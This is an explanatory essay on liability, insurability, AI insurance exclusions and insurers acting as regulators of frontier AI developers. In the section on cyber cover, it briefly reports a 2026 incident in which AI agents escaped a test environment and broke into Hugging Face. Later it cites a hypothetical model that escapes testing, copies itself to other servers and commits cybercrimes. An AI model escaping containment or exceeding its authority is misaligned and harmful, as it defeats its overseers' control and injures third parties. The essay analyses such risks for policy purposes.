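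The argument is strongest when people would trace an accident to one firm and customers or regulators would punish that firm severely. It is weaker when a rival's accident could also ruin the firm, because the firm's own care then protects only part of its value. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, discusses how an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. He also lists other pressures that can make firms less careful, including the race for market share and the prospect of a government rescue.

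In a race between developers, a high valuation also makes caution more expensive. Suppose delaying a model would cost a developer worth $2 trillion 5 per cent of its value, or $100 billion, and would remove a 1 in 100 chance of losing the whole firm. Removing that risk is worth only $20 billion to shareholders, so they would prefer to release the model without delay. The delay would cost society less than $100 billion, because much of the lost business would go to competitors. The benefit to society could be much larger than $20 billion if the harm exceeded the value of the firm.

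Managers may also have less to lose than shareholders do. In Akey and Appel's study, the increase in pollution came from firms whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. Stock options can have this effect because their holders gain when the price rises sharply but lose no more from a collapse than from a smaller fall. A company's size is therefore an incomplete guide to how it will behave, although a $2 trillion company has more to lose from a $50 billion accident than the example firm does.

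### Making others pay

A government could bar firms that hold too few assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm of their activity but not for an actual accident. A requirement to hold $50 billion would exclude almost every firm. Governments can instead require insurance, as Texas did for oil producers, or make somebody else liable for what the firm cannot pay. Shavell would extend liability only if the other party has assets at stake and some control over the firm.

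**Parents.** A parent company often meets both conditions, since it appoints the subsidiary's directors and approves its budget. Akey and Appel's results suggest that parent liability reduces pollution. But a parent can escape it by hiring an independent company. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Hansmann and Kraakman describe this as a way for Shell to insulate itself from liability for spills. The contractors might have far fewer assets with which to pay for one.

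Hansmann and Kraakman would make all shareholders liable for unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holdings. If the example firm caused its $50 billion accident, $48 billion would remain unpaid, and an investor with 1 per cent of the shares would owe $480 million. Investors would then have reason to look into a firm's dangers before buying its shares. The usual defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest in many companies without watching each one closely. Hansmann and Kraakman think the burden of proof now lies with its defenders, but they concede that the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish. Shareholders can also go bankrupt, so their liability would raise the limit on what victims can recover but not remove it.

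If a bank had to pay part of the damages a borrower owed, it would have reason to inspect the borrower and insist on precautions, but it would also charge for the risk. If it might owe $8 billion and put the odds at 1 in 100 each year, it would need roughly $80 million a year in extra interest. The firm pays this interest only as long as it survives, so the charge reduces what it gains by avoiding an accident. If the bank cannot observe how careful the firm is, it charges careful and careless borrowers the same, and lender liability could then make the firm less careful. A more modest reform would pay tort victims before secured lenders. Lenders would still charge for the risk, but a firm could no longer reduce what victims can collect by borrowing against its assets.

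**Directors.** The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress consider making managers and board members of frontier developers personally liable, both civilly and criminally, for a catastrophic failure. People who certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings would also be liable, and the company and its insurers would be barred from paying on their behalf. Few directors could pay a noticeable part of $50 billion, so the purpose would be deterrence. Shavell accepts that the threat of prison may influence people who have too little money to fear damages, but notes that criminal punishment is costly to society. Personal liability may also make directors too cautious, because they would risk ruin while receiving only a small part of the benefits of a useful but dangerous product. Some capable people would refuse the job, and a firm might instead appoint people who have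 little to lose.

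## When an uncertain harm can be insured

A government can require a firm to insure against damages it could not pay itself, but only if somebody will sell the insurance. A risk is uninsurable if private insurers will not cover it at any price the buyer would pay, or if the harm would be so large that no court could enforce an award for it. Unknown odds make a risk harder to insure, and very large losses, or losses that affect many customers at once, usually make it harder still.

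### How an insurer builds a premium

The yearly premium for a policy has four parts:

premium = p × L + X + r × K + A.

Here p is the chance of a claim and L its size, so p × L is the expected loss. X is the insurer's expenses. K is the capital it holds to pay claims in a bad year, and r is the extra return that investors demand for putting that capital at risk. A is a charge for ambiguity, which the insurer adds when it does not trust its estimate of p.

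Suppose that 10,000 firms each buy $1 million of cover, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, and expenses are assumed to add $2,500. The insurer expects 100 claims a year and will receive more than 130 in fewer than one year in 500. Capital to cover the extra 30 claims is $30 million, or $3,000 per policy. A 10 per cent return on that capital adds $300, so the premium is $12,800 before any charge for ambiguity.

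Now suppose the insurer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.5 per cent or 1.5 per cent. The expected loss is still $10,000. But if the higher figure is right, an ordinary year brings 150 claims and a bad one about 186. The insurer needs nearly three times as much capital, which adds $560 to the premium. Selling more policies averages out luck but would not remove this charge, because a mistake about the odds affects every policy in the same direction.

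For the hypothetical firm's $50 billion accident, the expected loss is between $5 million and $500 million a year. An insurer that covered the whole risk alone would need almost $50 billion of capital, which at 10 per cent would cost about $5 billion a year. The firm's activity earns $200 million. Even if everyone agreed on the lowest odds, the firm could not afford the premium, because the cost of capital hardly depends on the odds. Insurers can reduce this cost by sharing the risk and combining it with unrelated risks, if they can find enough.

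### The conditions of insurability

In *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982), Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures insurers), set out nine criteria for insurability that the industry still uses. The last column of the table shows which of the three difficulties makes each criterion hardest to meet.

| Criterion | What the insurer needs | What undermines it |
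|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Claims that arise by chance and independently | Correlated losses |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Very large or correlated losses |
| Average loss | A stable estimate of the typical claim | Deep uncertainty |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the odds | Deep uncertainty |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who do not know much more than it does | None of the three directly |
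| Adequate premium | A price that covers its costs and that customers will pay | All three |
| Coverage limits | A maximum payment that is safe for it and useful to customers | Very large or correlated losses |
| Public policy | Cover that does not conflict with society's values | None of the three directly |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows | None of the three directly |

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, summarises the results. Generative AI failed three criteria outright, raised significant challenges on five and passed one. CSIS lists maximum possible loss and information asymmetry among the failures, but it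 gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Losses from false AI content vary widely, which supports listing average loss. A chatbot's answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while a deepfake fraud cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

Information asymmetry leads to adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million claim, half have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. Ignoring expenses and capital, it must charge everyone the average expected loss of $5,050. The safer customers would pay about fifty times their expected loss of $100, so many of them leave. The insurer then has to raise its price towards $10,000, which drives out more of the safer customers. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which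 a customer takes less care because the insurer bears the loss.

Adverse selection requires customers to know more than the insurer. If nobody knows the odds, safe firms don't know that they are overpaying, so they have less reason to drop their insurance. But customers who use AI at least know which models they use and what they let those models do. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI and that most answers were based on opinion.

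### How underwriters price ambiguous odds

Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros tested whether insurers charge more when a risk is ambiguous in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993). They sent questionnaires to 190 insurance companies, and 171 underwriters at 43 of them replied. Underwriters decide which risks to accept and at what price. One scenario was earthquake damage. In the clear version, experts agreed on both the probability and the loss. In the other versions the best estimates were the same, but the experts disagreed about the probability, the loss had a wide range, or both. The table gives each version's average premium as a multiple of the clear version's.

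| Best estimates | Underwriters | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200, $1 million | 17 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.77 |
| 1 in 200, $10 million | 8 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| 1 in 100, $1 million | 23 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| 1 in 100, $10 million | 6 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.43 |

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Hogarth and Kunreuther reported experiments in which people trained in economics, including professional actuaries, priced insurance as buyers or sellers. Ambiguity raised prices most for improbable losses, and it affected sellers more than buyers. For rare hazards, the lowest price a seller will accept may therefore exceed the highest price a buyer will pay, even when both start from the same best estimate.

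Later studies divided ambiguity into imprecision, where experts agree on a range for the probability but can't narrow it, and conflict, where each expert gives a precise figure but the figures disagree. In 2007 Laure Cabantous found that 78 French actuaries charged more for ambiguous risks than for clear ones, and charged the most when experts conflicted. In 2011 she, Kunreuther and two colleagues put similar questions to American insurers. The insurers also charged extra for ambiguity, but they charged more for conflict than for imprecision only when the hazard was a flood or a hurricane. For a house fire, they charged less for conflict. The distinction between conflict and imprecision may matter for new technologies, where experts often give confident figures that are incompatible.

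These experiments are good evidence that professionals dislike ambiguous odds, but they don't reliably show how much a real policy would cost. Fewer than one in five of the underwriters approached in the 1993 survey replied, and the groups in the table are small. The respondents had no money at stake and answered alone, whereas an insurer's price also depends on its managers, reinsurers and competitors. They also had a best estimate to work from, which insurers facing deep uncertainty lack.

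The largest increase in the table, 77 per cent, is small compared with a hundredfold gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the odds. It is also smaller than the effect of correlated losses.

### One failure and thousands of claims

In the first example, the 10,000 customers had accidents independently. Suppose instead that they all use the same AI model, with a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flaw that costs each of them $1 million. Each customer's expected loss is still $10,000, but the insurer must now be able to pay $10 billion at once. The second row of the table shows a milder case, in which half of each customer's risk comes from independent accidents and half from a flaw that would hit half of the customers.

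| Pattern of losses | Extra capital per policy | Yearly cost of that capital | Premium before any ambiguity charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $3,000 | $300 | $12,800 |
| Partly shared | about $497,000 | about $49,700 | about $62,200 |
| Fully shared | $990,000 | $99,000 | $111,500 |

Insurers can divide the risk of a single $10 billion claim against one company. An insurer that bore it alone would need as much capital as for the fully shared flaw. For example, 100 insurers might cover 100 unrelated chemical plants, each with a 1 in 100 chance a year of a $10 billion accident. If each insurer covers one plant, it needs $9.9 billion beyond its expected loss. If each covers 1 per cent of every plant, it expects to pay for one accident a year, at a cost of $100 million. Capital for four more accidents, or $400 million, will then be enough in all but about one year in 2,000.

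Insurers cannot do this with AI models, because there are not 100 unrelated ones. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Dividing the policies among more insurers does not help much if all their customers depend on the same few models. If one of those models failed, a reinsurer that had taken a small share from each insurer would receive claims from all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

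An insurer's total payout is also hard to estimate in advance. An insurer that covers a chemical plant writes one policy, which limits how much it will pay. If it covers 10,000 users of an AI model, each policy has a limit, but the insurer may not have set a limit across all of them, and it may not know which of its customers use that model.

Developers' contracts make such an accumulation more likely. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. These terms exempt intellectual property claims from the cap, but not claims for bodily injury or defamation. A flaw that might have led to one very large claim against the developer can therefore lead to thousands of claims against its customers and their insurers.

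How closely AI failures would coincide is still unclear. Customers give the same model different tasks and permissions, so a flaw that is costly for one may never affect another. These differences help, but even in the milder case in the table, the premium is nearly five times as high as with independent losses.

### Exclusions and silent cover in 2026

Most businesses that use AI have insurance policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have accepted the risk without charging for it. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

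Insurers can now remove part of this cover with standard wording. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes policy forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the exclusions.

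| Form | Harm it excludes when it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate policies for products and completed work |

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which would include an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The words "arising out of" also exclude more than a layman might expect, because the insurer does not have to show that AI was the only cause of the harm. For some specialised policies, the insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anybody.

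Filing for an AI exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, so the number of filings can overstate how far insurers have retreated from covering AI. More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings across 49 states by the middle of the year. AIG, for example, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it adopts the standard forms automatically, and it has said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion. Before the forms came into effect, George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately, but in November 2026 Bloomberg Law still described their rollout as limited.

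The London law firm Stewarts noted in *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026) that exclusions are also uncommon so far in cyber insurance. The firm's example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A typical cyber policy pays the victim of unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The operator's own cyber policy, however, would not automatically cover an attack by its agents on someone else.

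Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. In October 2026 the head of its brokerage business, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. If an insurer imposes such exclusions, Marsh will recommend that its clients seek cover elsewhere. Studer also argued that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a delivery van crashes on a route that an AI system planned, the insurer and the customer could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI. Marsh negotiates for buyers, so it has an interest in wide cover, but the objection is sound for any technology that becomes part of ordinary business.

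Few claims have reached insurers so far. Allianz Commercial estimated in a November 2026 report that the cases it was tracking could cost the whole industry about $100 million (summarised in IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz thinks the true figure is higher, because insurers may record AI losses as cyber, crime or product liability claims. Insurers have therefore added the exclusions mainly because they fear future losses, though lawsuits over generative AI are increasing quickly.

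### Specialist policies and cover for developers

Several companies sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, a reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Specialists such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell similar products, and CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has announced that from January 2027 it will offer a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy would pay, for example, when an agent exceeds its authority or exposes data.

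Buyers have to check what such a policy covers. Some policies cover only models the customer has declared, when used for their declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

These products are mostly for businesses that use AI. Testudo planned at its launch not to cover companies that develop it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). That sum would pay 0.6 per cent of a $50 billion loss. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Lewin-Smith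 told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

Anthropic told investors much the same in the registration statement for its share sale, which was public by late October 2026. It wrote that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the passage. Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and warned that it might have to bear significant losses without insurance.

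Companies have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of in such a document, so the statement is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic has measured the insurance industry's capacity. But it agrees with what insurers and brokers report, and with calculations based on insurers' capital. It also matters for the proposal to make developers buy insurance, because a law requiring $50 billion of private cover in 2026 would have amounted to a ban, while one requiring $300 million would have left nearly all of a catastrophe uninsured.

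### The precedent of cyber insurance

Many in the industry expect this shortage to pass. National Law Review predicts that AI insurance will follow the path of cyber insurance, which also began as silent cover in general policies. Insurers then excluded cyber losses from those policies, and a separate market grew up to cover them. On this view, exclusions are a normal early step, because few customers will buy a special policy while their ordinary one covers the same losses at no extra charge. Insurers that sell AI cover separately can also ask customers what systems they run, which begins to reduce the information asymmetry.

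There seems to be demand for AI insurance. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI risks. Over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. But respondents did not have to commit to buying, and a 10 per cent increase would cover little if losses are correlated.

CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. AI insurers may not be able to wait for claims data as cyber insurers did, because AI systems change faster than the data accumulate. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so a risk model fitted to last year's claims would describe systems that customers no longer use. They propose that insurers base prices partly on tests of the current system, much as cyber insurers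 learn from hired hackers. They argue that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers have shared data and standards. Some of them work for companies that sell or broker AI insurance, and the forecast depends on cooperation that had barely begun.

Cyber insurers also excluded part of the worst risk. Since Lloyd's issued bulletins in 2022 and 2024, cyber policies have widely excluded attacks by states, which could hit very many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurers similarly exclude, for now, accumulated losses that they cannot bear, such as those from the failure of a model on which many customers depend. For society-wide harm, they suggest other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. If AI insurance grows as cyber insurance did, businesses may be able to insure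 a chatbot's mistakes or an agent's misdirected payment long before anyone will insure a developer against the $50 billion accident.

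## Insurers as private regulators

A law requiring dangerous firms to buy insurance could cause more accidents, because insured firms may take less care (moral hazard). Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers can more than offset this effect. In Trout's more precise statement, buying insurance brings firms closer to the efficient levels of care and activity than liability, markets and self-interest alone would. Scholars agree that this sometimes happens, but disagree about how often and under what conditions.

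Insurers can influence their customers by making them pay the first part of any loss (the deductible) and by charging careful customers less. They can inspect customers' premises, require particular safeguards, and reject claims from customers who lied about those safeguards. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* also lists research, education and dealings with public regulators among insurers' regulatory activities.

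An insurer can also refuse to sell a policy. This stops an activity only if the customer cannot continue without insurance, as when a state requires it of drivers or a bank requires it of home buyers. Other customers may continue uninsured. CSIS describes American insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal", because they exclude it from their policies instead of setting standards that customers could meet.

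### A $10 billion policy

The hypothetical firm from earlier sections has $2 billion of assets and might cause $50 billion of harm, and it can halve the chance of the accident for $30 million a year. Suppose the law makes it hold a $10 billion liability policy, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay. The accident would use up the whole policy and then the firm's own assets, so $12 billion is now at stake. If the firm is strictly liable, it buys the precaution when

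chance × 12 billion × ½ > 30 million,

that is, when the annual chance exceeds 0.005, or 1 in 200. Without the policy the threshold was 3 per cent, so the firm would not have bought the precaution on anyone's estimate. But society would want it above about 1 in 830, and between 1 in 830 and 1 in 200 the firm still refuses it.

| Annual chance of the accident | Expected harm prevented per year | Firm's saving with no policy or a flat premium | Firm's saving with a premium priced to the risk |
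|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| 1 in 198 | $126 million | $5 million | $30.3 million |
| 1 in 100 | $250 million | $10 million | $60 million |

Most of the saving comes through the premium, so the insurer's estimate of the odds matters more than the manager's. A manager who thinks the accident practically impossible will still buy the precaution if the insurer puts the chance above 1 in 167, because the premium falls by more than the precaution's $30 million cost. If the insurer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, she will buy it only if her own estimate is above 1 in 40. Probably the best argument for involving an insurer when the odds are in dispute is that someone outside the firm has to estimate them and loses money if the estimate is too low.

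The gain disappears if the premium is flat, so that the firm pays the same however careful it is. The precaution then protects only the firm's own $2 billion, and the threshold goes back to 3 per cent. For smaller accidents, flat cover gives the firm less incentive to take care than having no insurance. An uninsured firm would bear the full loss from a $1 billion accident, while a firm with flat cover would pay nothing. A deductible of $200 million would restore a fifth of the incentive to prevent that accident. In practice an insurer will see some of a firm's precautions and miss others. If the premium fell by only half as much as the expected claims, the firm would buy the precaution once the chance exceeded about 1 in 117.

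These figures leave out the cost of the insurer's capital. If one insurer bore the whole policy, that cost would be about $1 billion a year at the 10 per cent rate used earlier, and the precaution would hardly reduce it.

Even without the charge for capital, the policy does more to make the firm careful than to limit its activity. At odds of 1 in 100, the firm would spend $30 million on the precaution and $50 million on the premium, and would expect to lose another $10 million of its own assets. That would leave $110 million of its $200 million earnings, so it would keep operating, while still causing $250 million a year of expected harm.

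### The case for insurers and the reply

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can regulate some activities better than governments do. Government inspectors are not paid by results and often see only a small sample of what an industry does, and courts learn only what the parties choose to tell them. An insurer has claims records from many customers and loses money when it misjudges a risk. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

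Insurers can also promote precautions that benefit people other than the buyer. In a summary of the article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. Too few drivers would buy one for their own benefit alone, but an insurer that covers thousands of cars gains from the wider protection, and insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for fitting one.

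The best evidence in the article concerns fuel storage tanks, which can leak into soil and groundwater. Some owners had relied on government funds that paid for clean-ups. When a change in the law made them switch to private insurance, whose premiums varied with the tank and its record, accidents fell by more than 20 per cent. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite an estimate that the switch prevented 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs.

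Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such results often show less than they seem to. Insurance can increase losses by making people less careful, so an insurer that causes fewer losses than a careless insurer would is only limiting that harm. The fuel tank study is open to this objection because the owners already had cover from the government funds. It is good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than cover that ignores risk, but it does not show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured owners would have been. However, many polluters could not pay for a clean-up out of their own assets, so uninsured owners might not have been very careful either.

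Critics also cite insurers that regulated badly. In several examples that Abraham and Schwarcz collected and Trout summarises, insurers underpriced risks to gain market share, failed to cooperate with one another, and encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Competition can explain some of this, since an insurer that pays to discover a better safeguard usually cannot stop its rivals from requiring it too. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds the more cynical objection that insurers may prefer some long-term risks to persist, because people don't buy insurance against dangers that no longer exist.

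Both sides can cite real cases, so it is more useful to ask which harms insurers handle well. Rappaport (2016) asked this about police misconduct, which he sorted by the size of the claims and the delay before victims make them. He concluded that insurers could plausibly take over some of the government's regulation of police violence, but not, at present, of the misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions. An insurer gains little this year from preventing claims it expects only many years later. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that workplace safety improved, especially at larger firms, when insurers adjusted premiums to each employer's accident record. This may be because a large employer has enough accidents for its record to be informative. Insurers can't adjust premiums this way for a firm that might cause a single catastrophe, because it has no record of such accidents.

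### What cyber insurers learned

Cyber insurance is the usual precedent for AI insurance, and it offers evidence on whether insurers reduce harm. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers tried for more than two decades to reduce their customers' risk and largely failed.

Insurers usually assessed customers with long questionnaires. A company might report that it used encryption or multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. But the answers often didn't show how it had set up these safeguards, and a badly configured safeguard may protect very little. Since insurers could not measure a customer's security, they mostly based premiums on its revenue or industry. These premiums were close to the flat premium in the example, and a company that improved its security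 often paid no less. Insurers could have inspected customers more thoroughly, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process, and an insurer that insisted on thorough inspections could lose business to one that did not.

Cyber insurers required some safeguards, including firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but often had little evidence about which worked best. Victims mostly had no legal duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

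The insurers' own claims files were less useful than they should have been, because they often did not record which safeguards had been in place. Insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation of a cyberattack, and the lawyers sometimes did not want such details written down or shared, in case a claimant used them in court. This protected the customer from liability and the insurer from larger payments, but it made later attacks harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise pay for lawyers and symbolic safeguards that reduce lawsuits without making AI systems safer.

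Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, and argues that insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers can spread a safeguard that experts already recommend even without being able to tell how much it helps. This would help less with frontier AI, where experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as testing and audits.

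Insurers in other fields have learned more from their claims. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. They credit the advice with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. They want AI insurers to build a shared database of incidents and governments to make companies disclose severe ones. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour compulsory reporting, but they would use it instead of relying on insurers to collect the data. Both groups therefore think AI insurers will not learn enough from their own claims.

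The tests that Trout and colleagues want insurers to use to set prices would also replace questionnaires. Before selling a policy, an insurer would ask which safety standards an auditor had checked the customer against, and would test the AI system or have somebody try to break it. It would repeat the tests while the policy ran. Underwriters seem to need the help, since nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls over autonomous AI agents. But an insurer that demands costly tests can lose customers to a less demanding rival, as cyber insurers could.

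### Which failures insurers can correct

If firms already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. In his framework, Trout therefore first asks what makes firms careless and whether an insurer could correct it, and then whether insurers in that market would do so. His employer sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

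The table lists the main causes of carelessness that he thinks insurers can correct.

| Cause | Why the firm takes too little care | What an insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proofness | It cannot lose more than it owns | Charge for harm the firm could not pay for |
| Shared benefits of safety research | It bears the cost while its rivals also benefit | Fund research for all its customers |
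| Hope of a government rescue | It expects taxpayers to bear part of the loss | Charge for losses the firm would have left to the state |
| Neglect of rare events | Its managers treat a very small chance as no chance | Model rare events and put a price on them |
| Short careers | Its managers expect to leave before any accident | Turn a distant loss into a yearly cost |

Trout thinks insurers are less likely than other firms to neglect rare events, partly because regulators make them prepare for such events. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200, but this requirement covers only risks that the insurer could reasonably foresee.

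He expects insurers to help most when an accident injures strangers, who cannot punish a careless firm by refusing to buy from it. His example is an AI model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He also notes that a firm cannot insure harm it causes on purpose, so insurers can reduce only accidental harm.

Premiums alone may do little about a race between developers, because competing firms that each paid a fair premium would still face the same choice between safety and speed. An insurer can do more by imposing one safety code on all its customers, because it does not care which of them wins the race. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety, though not necessarily the efficient level.

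Firms close to failure are a harder case. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that is more likely to fail from low profits than from an accident takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help much, and prefer requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this would bring more firms near closure. He adds that an insurer can inspect a firm, impose conditions on it or refuse to cover it.

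Trout applies the framework to frontier AI and finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof. He puts more weight on the race for market share, the industry's common reputation, the shared benefits of safety research, and overconfident founders. If he is right, the $10 billion policy would change a large developer's incentives less than it changes the example firm's. A developer with $100 billion in cash could already pay the first $10 billion of damages, so the policy would be useful mainly for its inspections and conditions.

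In Trout's framework, whether insurers would reduce harm depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. The relevant features of the risk include how fast it changes, how predictable it is, and how large and concentrated the losses are. Frontier AI is a difficult case on all of these. Trout also thinks insurance works best when a developer is liable without proof of fault, because lawyers then have fewer ways to argue it out of liability. Such a rule would address part of the problem with cyber insurance, where lawyers had a reason to keep evidence of fault out of the files.

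Trout argues that insurers will not realise their potential as private regulators unless governments intervene. He argues for a narrow, deep mandate rather than a broad, shallow one. It would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could use one to technically comply while keeping the money within its corporate group and without any outsider assessing the risk.

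Trout thinks a single specialised mutual, owned by these developers, should ideally cover them all. It could not lose customers to a less demanding rival, and it could recover the cost of safety research through fewer claims. But its owners would be the firms it was supposed to restrain. Each would have some reason to insist that the others take care, since it would help pay for their accidents. They would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient rules, particularly if they expected the government to pay for the worst losses. If the insurer underestimated a danger, it would have no competitor whose higher price might reveal the mistake.

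### Mandates for pathogen research and AI

Some laboratory experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily so scientists can study how a pandemic might begin. In 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of such research. A government could require laboratories to buy liability insurance and let insurers set the premiums, or it could commission an independent estimate of the risk and charge based on that. Either way, the research funder would weigh an experiment's scientific value against its full cost, including the danger to the public.

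Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes mandatory liability insurance for frontier developers. Yearly policies would cover a developer's operations as a whole, because its models and customers change too often for an insurer to price each activity separately, as it can with a laboratory experiment described in advance. The insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run it. It would base the premium on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer makes the model available. It would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward a developer for letting outsiders examine its models.

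Both proposals have difficulty with the worst case. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A $10 billion policy would cover less than 0.1 per cent of that loss, so its premium would reflect hardly any of the harm. A research funder could avoid this by using the commissioned estimate instead of insurance, since a charge for expected harm does not require anyone to hold $16 trillion. But the funder would then be setting a tax under deep uncertainty, and no insurer would lose money if the estimate was wrong.

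Weil accepts this limit and aims his mandate at the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. Trout's mandate concentrates on catastrophes, which he defines to include any large, rare and sudden accident above $100 million. Both mandates therefore cover such accidents when they cost between $100 million and the most that insurers can pay. They differ over routine claims, which Trout would leave out.

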